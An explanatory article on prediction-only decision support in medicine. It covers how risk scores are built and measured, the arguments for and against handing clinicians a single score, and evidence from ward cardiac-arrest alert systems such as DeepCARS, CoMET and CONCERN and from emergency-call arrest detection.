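# Prediction-only decision support: when passing a single score to a human fails, and what can be done instead

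## What a prediction-only system does and what it takes for granted

Prediction-only decision support is software that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, shows the estimate as a number or a tag such as "high risk", and leaves a human to interpret it and take any action. Hospitals use it to find patients who are about to get worse, schools to find pupils who may drop out, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use such a tool before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Researchers mostly study the same arrangement. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on people who make decisions with AI help, describes the usual set-up as a prediction or recommendation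 that the person can follow or ignore.

A prediction-only system has a seemingly modest role, which is to inform the human who makes the decision. Whether it helps depends on many things outside the model, so patients or defendants can end up no better off even when the model is accurate.

### From past records to a decision on the ward

DeepCARS, a product of the Korean company VUNO, estimates the risk that a patient on a general hospital ward will have a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Systems like it learn from past patients' records. *An Algorithm Based on Deep Learning for Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) describes an early model of this kind, which used data from 52,131 patients at two hospitals. Each record pairs measurements with a label, the recorded answer that researchers use to train and test the model. For vital signs taken at 8:00 on Monday,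 the label might be 1 if the heart stopped before 8:00 on Tuesday and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit these labels as closely as possible. The model can then produce an output for a new patient, whose label is not yet known.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Inha University Hospital in South Korea uses DeepCARS. Whenever staff record a patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, the system produces a risk score, a number that represents how likely an outcome is for one person within a stated time. The DeepCARS score runs from 0 to 100 and concerns cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The hospital set its alert threshold, the score above which the system notifies staff, at 95. A score of 95 does not mean a 95% chance of arrest.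 Of the 2,906 admissions that reached the threshold at least once, 1.58% had an arrest on the ward, compared with 0.07% of the others.

The score appears in the patient's electronic record, next to older warning scores. A rapid response team (hospital staff who assess and treat ward patients whose condition is worsening) reviews the alert and may advise ward staff to reassess the patient. At Inha, the team had five intensive care doctors and five nurses and worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. Staff were not required to change treatment because of an alert.

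### How to measure a score

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a case with convenient numbers. A model called ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women with a threshold of 10%, it did this:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
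| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases a system flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (414 of 578, or 72%). A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs this last number, because nobody yet knows whether the patient is a true case.

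Positive predictive value falls sharply when the outcome is rare. If ADNEX kept the same sensitivity and specificity but only 100 women in 10,000 had a malignant tumour, it would flag about 95 of them and some 3,530 women without one, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. Cardiac arrest on a ward is rarer still. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023) counted 0.90 arrests per 1,000 admissions at four Korean hospitals in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*.

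The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who had an arrest scored 90 and 60, and two who did not scored 70 and 20. There are four ways to pair a patient who had an arrest with one who did not, and the model ranks three of those pairs correctly (only 60 against 70 is wrong), so its AUC is 0.75. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

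The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which none of these statistics measures. If treating a true case does good B and treating a non-case does harm H, treatment is worthwhile at probability p when pB exceeds (1 − p)H. The right threshold t therefore satisfies t/(1 − t) = H/B. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine needless extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated. When clinicians from different countries discussed ADNEX, they judged thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 needless operations for each useful one.

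### Six assumptions

For the whole chain to help anyone, six things have to be true.

1. The true outcome is known for past cases. A lender knows who repaid among the people who got loans, but has no answer for the applicants it turned away.
2. The outcome predicted is the one that matters. Many American health insurers and hospitals pick patients for extra care by their predicted costs. Liu and colleagues point out that billing records contain costs, whereas the purpose of the programmes is to meet medical need.
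3. The score tells the person what to do. Two students may have the same high risk of leaving school, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring would help only the first. In the courts, the same estimate that a defendant will miss a hearing can lead a judge to jail or to supervised release.
4. The person combines the score well with what they already know. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is high because he has just climbed the stairs, and has to guess how much of the score that explains. People can trust a score too much (automation bias) or hardly look at it. In one large trial of a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, Liu and colleagues report.
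5. Someone has the time and means to act. An alert at Inha at two o'clock on a Sunday morning reached a ward whose rapid response team was off duty.
6. Every case should take the same route. The software hands the obvious case and the baffling one to the same person in the same form, though a machine could perhaps settle the obvious one alone, and the baffling one may call for a specialist or another test.

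### The case for the single score

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) give the best theoretical defence of prediction-only systems in *Prediction Policy Problems*, where they compare two policymakers. One is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, and needs to know whether dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

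In their notation Y is the outcome (rain), X₀ the decision and π the payoff. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision. An umbrella's direct value depends on whether it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The product (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀) is the value of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction problem remains. A rain dance has no direct value, so only the causal problem remains.

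Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Recovery takes months and the benefit builds up over years, so an operation on someone who soon dies is futile. Using insurance claims for 98,090 patients, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all the patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth that the model ranked riskiest. They estimate that giving that tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk people who would have lived.

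In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise that trade because nearly four people wait due to a wrong prediction for every futile operation avoided. They also object that the model predicts death rather than who would benefit from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this second objection by checking visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections, and they found no sign that the riskiest patients had more to gain. For the riskiest 1%, the same arithmetic gives a better trade of roughly three people postponed for every two futile operations avoided, and Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker there. Still, they report finding no real problem in which the best intervention could be chosen without causal modelling. Umbrella problems probably exist, but they seem much rarer than the 2015 paper suggests.

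Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces the empirical defence of prediction-only systems to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and added up the points. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's score. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every man.

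The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such comparisons in a 1954 book, with similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 predictions, formulas did clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about as well in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable, given how the contests work. Group together all people with identical recorded data x, and let qₓ be the share of the group who have the outcome. Both contestants see only x, so each must give everyone in the group the same prediction p. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when y happens, the group's average is

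qₓS(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ)S(p, 0)

and the best p depends on nothing except qₓ and the scoring rule. Suppose that 30 of 100 men with the same record reoffend, and that the score is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 for each of them gives an average error of 0.21, and a psychiatrist who predicts 0.5 gets 0.25. No prediction beats 0.3. Counting past cases is the natural way to find that number, provided the future resembles the past.

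The proof also limits the result to cases where there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, both sides have the same information, and performance is judged by averages. Clinicians object that they notice things outside the data. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. He replied that someone should count how often the clinician's exceptions turn out right, and ignore them if the formula does better.

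That reply fits badly with prediction-only design. The contests compare a formula with an expert, so they are good evidence for letting software make the prediction. But they do not show that an expert who is given the formula's output does better than the formula alone, and Meehl often advised against letting the expert revise that output.

Low cost is a simpler argument for prediction-only systems. Inha hired nobody and kept its existing workflow. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found a "free lunch" in every case. The paper treats this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. Upkeep still costs money. Recht notes that medical risk scores go out of date within years but may stay unchanged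 for decades.

Responsibility is another reason to leave the final decision to a person. Lai and colleagues observe that full automation is often undesirable in medicine and criminal justice for safety, ethical and legal reasons. A doctor or judge who makes the final decision can be questioned about it and can refuse to follow the prediction.

### Why a better model is not enough

When one of these systems disappoints, improving the model helps if the predictions were the problem. But a better model cannot supply a rapid response team on a Sunday or turn a forecast of medical costs into a measure of need. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted. These patients were at lower risk because hospitals tended to send them to intensive care, and fitting the same records more closely would only have reproduced that pattern more faithfully.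 An accurate model can also cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows how a model that guides treatment can bring about the bad outcomes it predicts. Even a perfect forecast may be a poor guide to which action to take.

None of this shows up in the usual statistics. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but every woman would then fall far below the 10% threshold for extensive surgery. They argue that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model.

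The six assumptions need to be checked in specific settings, and each case below tests at least one of them.

| Case | Assumption it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrest alerts on hospital wards | The score tells staff what to do, and they have time to do it |
| Software that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls | The person combines the output well with what they already know |
| Forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest | The true outcome is known for past cases |
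| Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics | Someone has the means to act |
| Screening systems that decide alone or pass on hard cases | Every case should take the same route |
| Models that help to choose a treatment | The outcome predicted is the one that matters |
| A sepsis tool rebuilt around the steps of diagnosis | The score tells the person what to do |
| Short lists of possible answers | The person combines the output well with what they already know |

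## Predicting cardiac arrest on hospital wards

Up to 5% of hospital patients get seriously worse during their stay. Staff are often slow to step up care, and *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) links these delays to longer stays and more deaths. Hospitals try to catch such patients early with a rapid response team and a warning score. In the widely used National Early Warning Score (NEWS), each vital sign adds more points the further it is from normal, and a total of 5 commonly triggers a review.

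A review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical research, concluded that the combination may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths on adult wards. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the published plan for the VITAL-MD trial, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the scores, which miss many patients in trouble and produce too many false alarms. If they are right, a more accurate score such as DeepCARS should prevent arrests, but it may not if the problem is what happens after an alert.

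### How DeepCARS turns vital signs into an alert

DeepCARS takes in the four vital signs that nurses already record, the patient's age, and the time of each measurement. It uses the whole series since admission, so it can treat a pulse that has jumped from 75 to 110 overnight differently from one that has been 110 all week. If a reading is missing, the software reuses the last one. A neural network trained on past admissions converts the series into the risk score.

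The short list of inputs makes the system easy to install, but it also limits the information in an alert. A patient with a blood infection and a patient who is bleeding internally could both score 96. The VITAL-MD protocol lists 15 reasons for acting on an alert, including septic shock, arrhythmia and respiratory distress. The possible responses range from suctioning the airway to putting the patient on a ventilator. DeepCARS leaves that choice to the staff, whereas *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to suggest treatments for such patients.

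DeepCARS predicts deterioration better than the older scores. Cho and colleagues ran the scores side by side for three months at four Korean teaching hospitals and tested how well each predicted a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. DeepCARS had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. At thresholds that gave the same sensitivity, it set off fewer than a third as many alarms as NEWS. Rapid response teams took some action after 22% of its alarms and 10% of the NEWS alarms.

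These figures depend partly on what the staff did. The hospitals had 355 unplanned transfers to intensive care and only 50 arrests, so the AUC mostly measures how well the scores predicted transfers rather than cardiac arrests. Doctors decide on transfers, and the rapid response teams who advised them could see all the scores on a dashboard. An alarm that persuaded a doctor to move a patient would therefore count as a correct prediction. The older scores on the dashboard could have benefited in the same way, so DeepCARS is probably still the better predictor.

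### The price of an alert

Reducing the number of alarms matters because staff who keep answering false ones become slower to respond or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Park and colleagues, who ran the DeepCARS study at Inha University Hospital, cite an earlier project that automated NEWS but did not reduce deaths or intensive care transfers. They attribute this to excessive alerts.

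A hospital can always have fewer alarms by raising the threshold, but then it misses more patients. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, put numbers on the trade-off for VC-MAES, another Korean system with a score from 0 to 100. They used records from 48,790 admissions at one hospital and compared several ways of choosing the threshold. Three of them gave these results:

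| How to choose the threshold | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 15 | 78% | 84% | 19.2 |
| Keep the workload between 3 and 10 alarms | 29 | 59% | 95% | 6.4 |
| Best balance of sensitivity and positive predictive value (F1 score) | 60 | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

On a full ward of 30 beds, the textbook threshold of 15 would produce about six alarms a day, and a threshold of 29 about two. Jang and colleagues, several of whom work for the company AITRICS, recommend 29. At that threshold, the system misses about four in ten deteriorating patients, compared with two in ten at 15, and the first warning comes about half an hour later. This may well be the right choice, but it means that the number of patients a system catches depends partly on the hospital's staffing, which a paper that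 reports only the AUC leaves out.

### The Inha study

Park and colleagues studied DeepCARS at Inha throughout 2023. Their figures for 35,627 ward admissions give this table:

| | Arrest on the ward | No arrest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached 95 at least once | 46 | 2,860 | 2,906 |
| Score never reached 95 | 24 | 32,697 | 32,721 |
| Total | 70 | 35,557 | 35,627 |

DeepCARS flagged 46 of the 70 admissions with an arrest, a sensitivity of 66%. Staff would have to review 63 flagged admissions for each one with an arrest. The table slightly overstates the system's performance because it counts alerts at any time during the stay, not only in the 24 hours before the arrest. It may also understate performance, because if staff prevented an arrest after an alert, the alert counts as a false alarm.

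To find out whether staff had saved any patients, Park and colleagues split the flagged admissions into two groups. In the guided group (1,409 admissions, 48.4%), staff reassessed the patient or gave extra treatment within 24 hours of the first alert. The other 1,497 admissions formed the usual care group. Fifteen patients in the guided group had an arrest (1.06%), compared with 31 in usual care (2.07%), and 24 patients in the guided group died in hospital (1.70%), compared with 41 in usual care (2.74%). After statistical adjustment, the guided group's risk of arrest was 0.54 times that of usual care (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88).

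Park and colleagues call this a non-randomized controlled trial, but nobody decided beforehand who would get which care. The researchers sorted patients by something that happened after the alert, which can by itself create a difference between the groups, a problem epidemiologists call immortal time bias. A patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert, before anyone reached the bedside, could count as usual care, while a patient in the guided group had to go without an arrest until staff responded.

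A little of this is enough to produce Inha's result. Suppose that alerts are useless, and that 30 of 2,000 flagged patients will have an arrest whatever anyone does. Ten of those arrests happen before staff can respond, so all ten are counted under usual care. Staff then respond to a random half of the remaining 1,990 patients, and the other 20 arrests split evenly. The guided group has 10 arrests among 995 patients (1.0%) and usual care has 20 among 1,005 (2.0%), so the useless alerts appear to halve the risk.

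The survival curves have a related problem. They measure survival from the staff response for guided patients but from the alert for usual-care patients, so deaths in the first hours after an alert counted only against usual care.

Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff acted 20 to 24 hours after the alert as when they acted within four hours. Acting sooner may have saved lives, but staff may also have left stable-looking patients alone and stepped in late only for those who began to collapse. In that case, the patients' decline would explain the late response.

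The two groups of patients also differed. Those in usual care were two years older on average and in worse condition on admission, and many arrived when the rapid response team was off duty. But guided patients looked slightly sicker at the time of the alert, with an average NEWS of 4.1 against 3.8, which should have made their results worse. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, department, season, day of the week and NEWS at admission. They had also planned to adjust for patients' other illnesses but could not get the data.

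The researchers calculated that an unmeasured difference between patients could explain away the result if it were associated with both the staff response and the arrests by a risk ratio of about 3.1. A risk ratio of only about 1.5 would be enough to extend the confidence interval to include no effect, and being admitted at a weekend with failing kidneys might have an association that strong. The calculation covers only differences between patients, so it doesn't address the timing problem.

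The numbers are also small. If eight of the patients who had an arrest under usual care had been in the guided group instead, the difference would have disappeared. Two authors, Mincheol Kim and Kyung-Jae Cho, had e-mail addresses at VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and the hospital registered the study more than ten months after it ended. None of this shows that the alerts failed. The results are what one would expect if the alerts saved some lives, but they would look roughly the same if the alerts saved none.

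### DeepCARS without a rapid response team

A second study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), compared admissions before and after three smaller Korean hospitals installed DeepCARS. This design avoids sorting patients by what staff did. None of the hospitals had a rapid response team. Nurses and doctors saw an alert in the patient's record when the score was 90 or more, but had no rule for how to respond. Four of the nine authors worked for VUNO.

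The study covered 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025:

| | Before DeepCARS | After DeepCARS | Adjusted rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 70,933 | 93,828 | |
| Arrests on the ward | 102 (0.14%) | 108 (0.12%) | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.96) |
| Deaths in hospital | 897 (1.26%) | 983 (1.05%) | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) |

This is better evidence than Inha's, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of DeepCARS from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the hospitals installed the system at similar times and the two periods hardly overlapped. When the researchers matched patients by hospital and year, the ratio for arrests was 0.73, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32, which is too wide to show whether arrests fell or rose. The fall in deaths remained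 after matching. Korea also had a national healthcare crisis in 2024, which at one of the hospitals spanned almost the whole period with DeepCARS.

The paper's rate ratio of 0.85 means about 173 fewer deaths than expected after installation, but only 1,240 admissions in that period had an alert. If the alerts caused the whole fall, they saved about one in seven patients who had an alert, which would be very surprising for an optional message on a screen. Staff could also have reacted to scores too low to trigger an alert, but it seems likelier that much of the fall had other causes.

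The other calculation concerns how patients fared after an arrest. Before DeepCARS, 63 of the 102 patients who had an arrest died or left hospital with severe brain damage. Afterwards, 85 of 108 did. That is 8.9 per 10,000 admissions before and 9.1 after, so arrests with these outcomes did not become rarer. The fall came entirely from arrests that patients survived without severe brain damage, which went from 5.5 to 2.5 per 10,000. Kim, Yoo and colleagues suggest that DeepCARS may have prevented the more reversible arrests and not the less reversible ones. That is possible, but preventing those arrests would then have helped patients less than the headline figure implies.

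The alerts also did not clearly speed up treatment. Patients with an alert reached critical care 16 hours sooner and had their antibiotics stepped up 2.6 hours sooner on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers did not record whether staff noticed or followed the alerts.

Every study in this area also faces the problem that an arrest counts only if staff try to restart the heart. If an alert leads a doctor to discuss a do-not-resuscitate order with a dying patient's family, the hospital may record one fewer arrest even though the patient lived no longer. In the study by Cho and colleagues, rapid response teams suggested such an order in 56 admissions, more than the 50 that had an arrest. Kim, Yoo and colleagues checked for this effect by counting deaths after attempted resuscitation and found no clear change (a ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.76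 to 1.15). This is some reassurance that the orders did not distort the results, but it is also another sign that the deadliest arrests continued as before.

### The randomized trial

VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial at four large Korean hospitals including Inha, should provide stronger evidence than the Inha study. All four hospitals started with ordinary care, then switched on DeepCARS in random order, one every 2.4 months. Before the switch, the software calculated scores but kept them hidden, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients by the same rule in both periods. A patient admitted after the switch counts as treated even if staff ignored the alert, which removes the flaw in the Inha study. Recruitment ended on 31 March 2026, and the team expects to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

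VUNO hosts the trial's database, but its staff cannot see outcomes until the database is final, and independent statisticians will do the analysis. Two other features of the plan are more worrying.

The trial's planners assumed that 6.70% of flagged patients would have an arrest under ordinary care, and that DeepCARS would cut this to 4.00%. With 7,002 flagged patients, half in each period, that means about 375 arrests. In the Inha study, only 2.07% of the usual care group had an arrest. At that rate, and with the same 40% reduction, there would be about 116 arrests, and the trial could easily miss a real benefit. The hospitals set their own thresholds and the trial admits more kinds of patients, so the rate may be higher than in the Inha study. If it isn't, an inconclusive result will be weak evidence against DeepCARS.

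The protocol also bars hospitals that have already used DeepCARS. But Inha used it throughout 2023 and took part in the 2021–22 accuracy study. Its staff therefore already knew the system during the trial's "before" period, and anything they had learned from it would make the two periods more alike.

### Showing the risk in some beds and not in others

Researchers at the University of Virginia have finished a randomized trial of a similar idea. Their system, CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories), uses the electrical signal from heart monitors, laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses enter. Every 15 minutes it updates a display that shows how far a patient's risk of getting worse has risen above normal.

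Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) described the trial's design in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*. They divided an 85-bed heart floor into 14 clusters of about six beds. Every two months, a new random draw decided which clusters would have the display. The other beds had the usual monitoring and no score. They planned to run the trial for 20 months from January 2021, with about 10,424 admissions.

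The main outcome was the number of hours without a serious event in the first 21 days. Serious events were death, cardiac arrest, emergency transfer to intensive care, emergency intubation and emergency surgery. A patient who went home without one scored the full 504 hours. A patient who needed an emergency transfer in hour 26 scored 25, and a patient who died scored 0. Because this outcome combines several events, a benefit is easier to detect than it would be with a count of arrests.

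CoMET was more than the "passive visual display" described in the protocol for VITAL-MD, because research coordinators joined the ward rounds, brought up the display and answered questions about it. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines asked the nurse to check the patient and consider telling a doctor, but the researchers did not require any response. They expected an individual nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts, so alarm fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the result.

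The results appeared in February 2026, in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, by Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues. Displaying the risk did not improve patients' outcomes, and the VITAL-MD protocol counts the trial as negative.

The design did make a benefit hard to find. The same nurses and doctors cared for patients in both kinds of bed. More than 120 clinicians had attended training sessions before the trial began, and they could apply what they had learned about early signs of trouble to every patient. Patients also changed rooms, and rooms changed status during a patient's stay. The planners expected to lose 11% of patients from the main outcome for these reasons, so they made the trial larger. A larger trial makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the patients who move are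 sicker or healthier than the rest.

Another explanation is that CoMET predicts badly. Kim, Yoo and colleagues point to AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 in its development, well below the figure for DeepCARS, and add that the pandemic may have disrupted the trial. But *Artificial Intelligence Tool Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Patient Deterioration During Pandemic*, a notice from AHRQ, the American agency that funded the work, describes a study that found CoMET very accurate during the pandemic. If the notice is right, the negative result counts more heavily against simply showing staff a score. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, a smaller study by Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, doesn't resolve this, because the fall in arrests after a children's intensive care unit introduced CoMET was not statistically significant.

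Displaying a score does seem to have helped one group of patients. Keim-Malpass and colleagues describe an earlier trial with more than 3,000 very premature babies, in which showing staff a score based on heart rate reduced deaths by 20%. The score was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors knew how to test for and treat. Adults on a heart ward can get worse in many ways, and the CoMET guidelines mention taking a blood culture, giving oxygen, calling the rapid response team, or just looking again in an hour. This kind of score is probably more useful for the babies because it leaves staff less to work out.

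### Attaching a response to the score

Alerts can also fail to help patients when they reach someone who can act, as two older American trials show. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one, so the software was identifying patients at higher risk. Yet notifying a nurse made no difference to how many patients died or went to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) reported a similar result for intensive care when alerts went straight to the rapid response team. Among 571 patients on eight wards, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent to the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden.

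In the best-known success, a large American programme that Gabriel Escobar and co-authors described in 2020, alerts went first to nurses working remotely rather than to ward staff. Deaths and admissions to intensive care both fell. This arrangement addresses alarm fatigue because nurses whose job is to read alerts can discard the false ones before they disturb the ward.

It is much less clear that the prediction model caused the improvement. Kim, Yoo and colleagues note that the hospitals also reorganised their rapid response systems and added many staff. Experienced nurses who spend their shifts searching records for deteriorating patients might find many of them with an ordinary warning score. The programme compared outcomes under all these changes with outcomes before them. To isolate the model's effect, a trial would have to give one group of hospitals the extra nurses and the model,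 and another group the same nurses without it. A later project that combined an AI score with a redesigned workflow also reported fewer deaths, but it too relied on a comparison with earlier patients.

This matters a great deal for anyone who cites the 2020 result in support of a score on its own, though it may not matter much to a hospital manager, because the hospital would buy the whole package. Park and colleagues argue that Korea lacks the staff for such programmes and that DeepCARS can help without them. That could be true, but the programme's success is not evidence that DeepCARS can help without one.

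The Epic Deterioration Index, a score from a major American supplier of electronic health records, has been evaluated more carefully. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are medically almost the same, but only patients in the first trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and what staff did about it.

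The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or an arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention. This result is far more convincing than the comparison at Inha, because staff behaviour did not determine which group a patient was in. It applies only to patients near the threshold, though, and staff decide when to make rapid response calls and transfers. If an alert brings a nurse and a doctor together early, they may see no need to call the rapid response team, which would lower the measured rate even if the patient's condition did not improve.

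The design cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the response either, since both begin at the same threshold. The Stanford researchers planned from the start to study the model and the work around it as a single system (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*). That is a sensible way to design a service, but it leaves the value of the prediction itself unknown.

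### A score made from nurses' worry

Results so far suggest that scores help, if at all, when a hospital organizes a response to them. The CONCERN trial is the strongest evidence against treating this as a rule.

Nurses often sense that something is wrong before the vital signs show it. A worried nurse checks on the patient more often, takes readings at unusual times and adds comments to the chart. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper on the method behind CONCERN, colleagues rarely look at these comments, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the vital signs change. On paper charts, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, but electronic records have no equally visible signal.

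CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) combines machine learning with software that analyses written text, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The model looks for charting patterns that suggest closer watching, such as how often and when nurses assess the patient. Every hour it produces an easy-to-read risk score in the electronic record. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes this as making nurses' instincts visible to the entire care team. The designers wanted the score to get nurses and doctors talking about a patient sooner. CONCERN is still prediction-only decision support, because the team decided what to do for the patient.

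Rossetti and colleagues reported the results in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* in April 2025. They randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. According to the summary in NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner.

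Random assignment rules out the main problems with the Inha study, and death is a more objective outcome than a transfer or a call to the rapid response team. Because this trial randomized units rather than beds, fewer staff would have cared for patients in both groups than in the CoMET trial. On this evidence, a displayed score can save lives on adult wards.

We can only guess why CONCERN worked where CoMET did not. The most plausible explanation is that CONCERN gives doctors information they would otherwise have missed. A high DeepCARS score is based on pulse and blood pressure readings that doctors can already find in the chart. With CONCERN, a high score means that a nurse who has been at the bedside is behaving as if something is wrong. The score doesn't name a treatment, but the natural next step is to go and ask the nurse, who may know more.

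A reduction in deaths of more than 40% is very large for a display, so the result should be treated with caution until it is repeated. The VITAL-MD protocol criticizes the trial for taking place largely in the environment where the researchers had developed the system. This criticism comes from a team with a competing product to test, but it is especially relevant to CONCERN because charting habits differ between hospitals, whereas pulse and temperature mean much the same everywhere. Nurses who are too busy to make extra checks or write comments may be just as worried about a patient but record almost nothing that the software can detect.

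## Detecting cardiac arrest during emergency calls

Emergency calls are a good place to test whether people make proper use of a prediction. If software detects during a call that someone's heart has stopped, the caller should start chest compressions and an ambulance should set off at once. A trained dispatcher is already on the line. The right response is much less clear after an alert on a hospital ward, where staff still have to work out what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it.

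### The Copenhagen system

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognize about three quarters of these. Many patients gasp for a while after the heart stops, and callers can easily mistake this for breathing. A missed arrest is dangerous because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, an article that uses the Copenhagen system as its example.

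The company Corti built software to help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest. It transcribed the call and estimated from the text how likely an arrest was, updating the estimate every second using everything said so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that dispatchers could not check whether the alert was right because it gave no reason.

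Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which involved a cardiac arrest. The software recognized 84% of the arrests and the dispatchers 72%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers. Part of its advantage came from calls where the caller could not get to the patient.

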